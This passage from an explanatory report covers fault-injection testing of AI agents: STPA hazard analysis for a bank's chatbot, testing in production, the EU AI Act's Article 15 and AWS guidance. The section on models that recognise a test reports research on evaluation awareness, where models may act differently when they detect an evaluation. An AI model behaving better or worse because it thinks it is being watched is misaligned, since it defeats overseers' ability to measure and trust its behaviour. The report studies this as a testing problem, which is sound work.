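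A fault-injection test can't cover faults that nobody thought to inject. The 21 gaps in the 2024 survey involved failures that somebody had already reported. To look for unreported failures, testers can start from the harm they want to avoid and work backwards to the faults that could cause it.

### Choosing faults from hazards

A method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a talk by the engineer Yury Niño, applies it to a bank's conversational agent:

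1. List the unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the bank, these include a privacy breach, an unintended payment and a loss of service.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows which component gives commands to which, and what feedback it receives.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe. A payment order could be missing, unwanted or too late, for example.
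4. Turn each unsafe command into a hypothesis, and choose a fault that tests it.

One hypothesis is that the service stays available when the bank's systems respond slowly. To test it, engineers delay every call to the bank by five seconds while many customers use the agent. In the talk, the test fails if the customer sees a timeout and the bank has not processed the transaction. If the bank has paid despite the timeout, there is a risk of the double payment described earlier, so the test should compare the bank's records with the agent's in both cases.

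Another hypothesis involves no broken component. When a customer remarks, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop", the agent must not buy the laptop. Random faults in servers and networks would never produce this situation. Random injection also found no hazards in self-driving software, where DriveFI's guided search found some.

STPA still depends on the people who draw the diagram. If they forget a connection, the tests will not cover it. The talk gives no count of the weaknesses the method found, so it is reasonable to expect an advantage over simpler ways of choosing faults for AI agents, but there is little measurement to support that expectation.

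### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a server, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes two ways this could distort a result. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In a fault test, the first kind of model might check every tool reply for a trap, and the second might carelessly repeat a payment.

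Models seem to represent internally whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the internal values of six models. For every model, it scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether it does. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, their behaviour changes little. However, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

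Crude faults probably make it easier for a model to recognize a test. A session in which the customer is named "Test User" and every tool fails at the first call looks little like ordinary work. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real requests and injecting faults at realistic rates. They can also check whether the model's output mentions a test. Even with these steps, they can't be sure that the model hasn't noticed the test.

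### Testing in production

A test is most realistic when it runs on the real service. The published principles of chaos engineering recommend this, since a copy of a service rarely has the same traffic, data and settings. Testing on the real service also lets a company test its staff. Google has run company-wide exercises called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) since 2006, according to Google's talk. It combines real and fictitious outages, and sometimes excludes the people who know how to fix a problem to see whether the others can manage. For tests of language models, real customers' requests have the further advantage of containing no artificial clues that a test is under way.

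The objection is that real customers bear the failures. Suppose a company wants to measure a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point. It would need about 1,825 injections by the earlier formula, and about 91 of them would cause a failure for a customer. That may be acceptable when a video starts late, but not when the failure affects a payment or a medical record, or deletes a file. An agent can cause such harm faster than an engineer can stop the experiment.

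Production tests suit faults with small, reversible effects, injected into a limited share of the traffic with an automatic stop. They work better for confirming that a safeguard switches on than for measuring rates, which requires many failures. A company can first measure rates on a copy of the system. Google's framework for AI agents runs its experiments before production, although the talk lists production testing among the field's principles.

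### What the law and industry guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal requirement for fault tolerance in AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those from contact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not mention fault injection or set a minimum score. Under it, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

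The duty in Article 15, like the rules on human oversight, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments postponing it were in force by 29 July 2026. The delay gives standards bodies time to define a test, which the article needs. "As resilient as possible" could mean tolerating 90% of injected faults or 99.9%, and neither figure means much without a fault model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article. For now, a compliance list in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes recorded tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions", and a fault-injection report could serve as such a record.

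*AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, advises companies that run agents to inject faults at least once a month. Before each experiment, they should write down which fallback should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Failed tests should block new software releases. The document also advises companies to run the experiments outside production and to have the operations team practise every quarter with deliberate failures in a realistic copy of the service.

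Writing down pass criteria and testing before each release are sound advice, especially since a new model can invalidate old results. The monthly interval is harder to judge because AWS offers no data to support it. A team that changes its model every week would need to test more often. AWS also sells the fault-injection service it recommends. The faults it lists for that service are throttled requests, failed machines and broken network connections, which are mostly easy to detect. A company could pass tests for all of these every month without learning how its agent responds to a false report of success.
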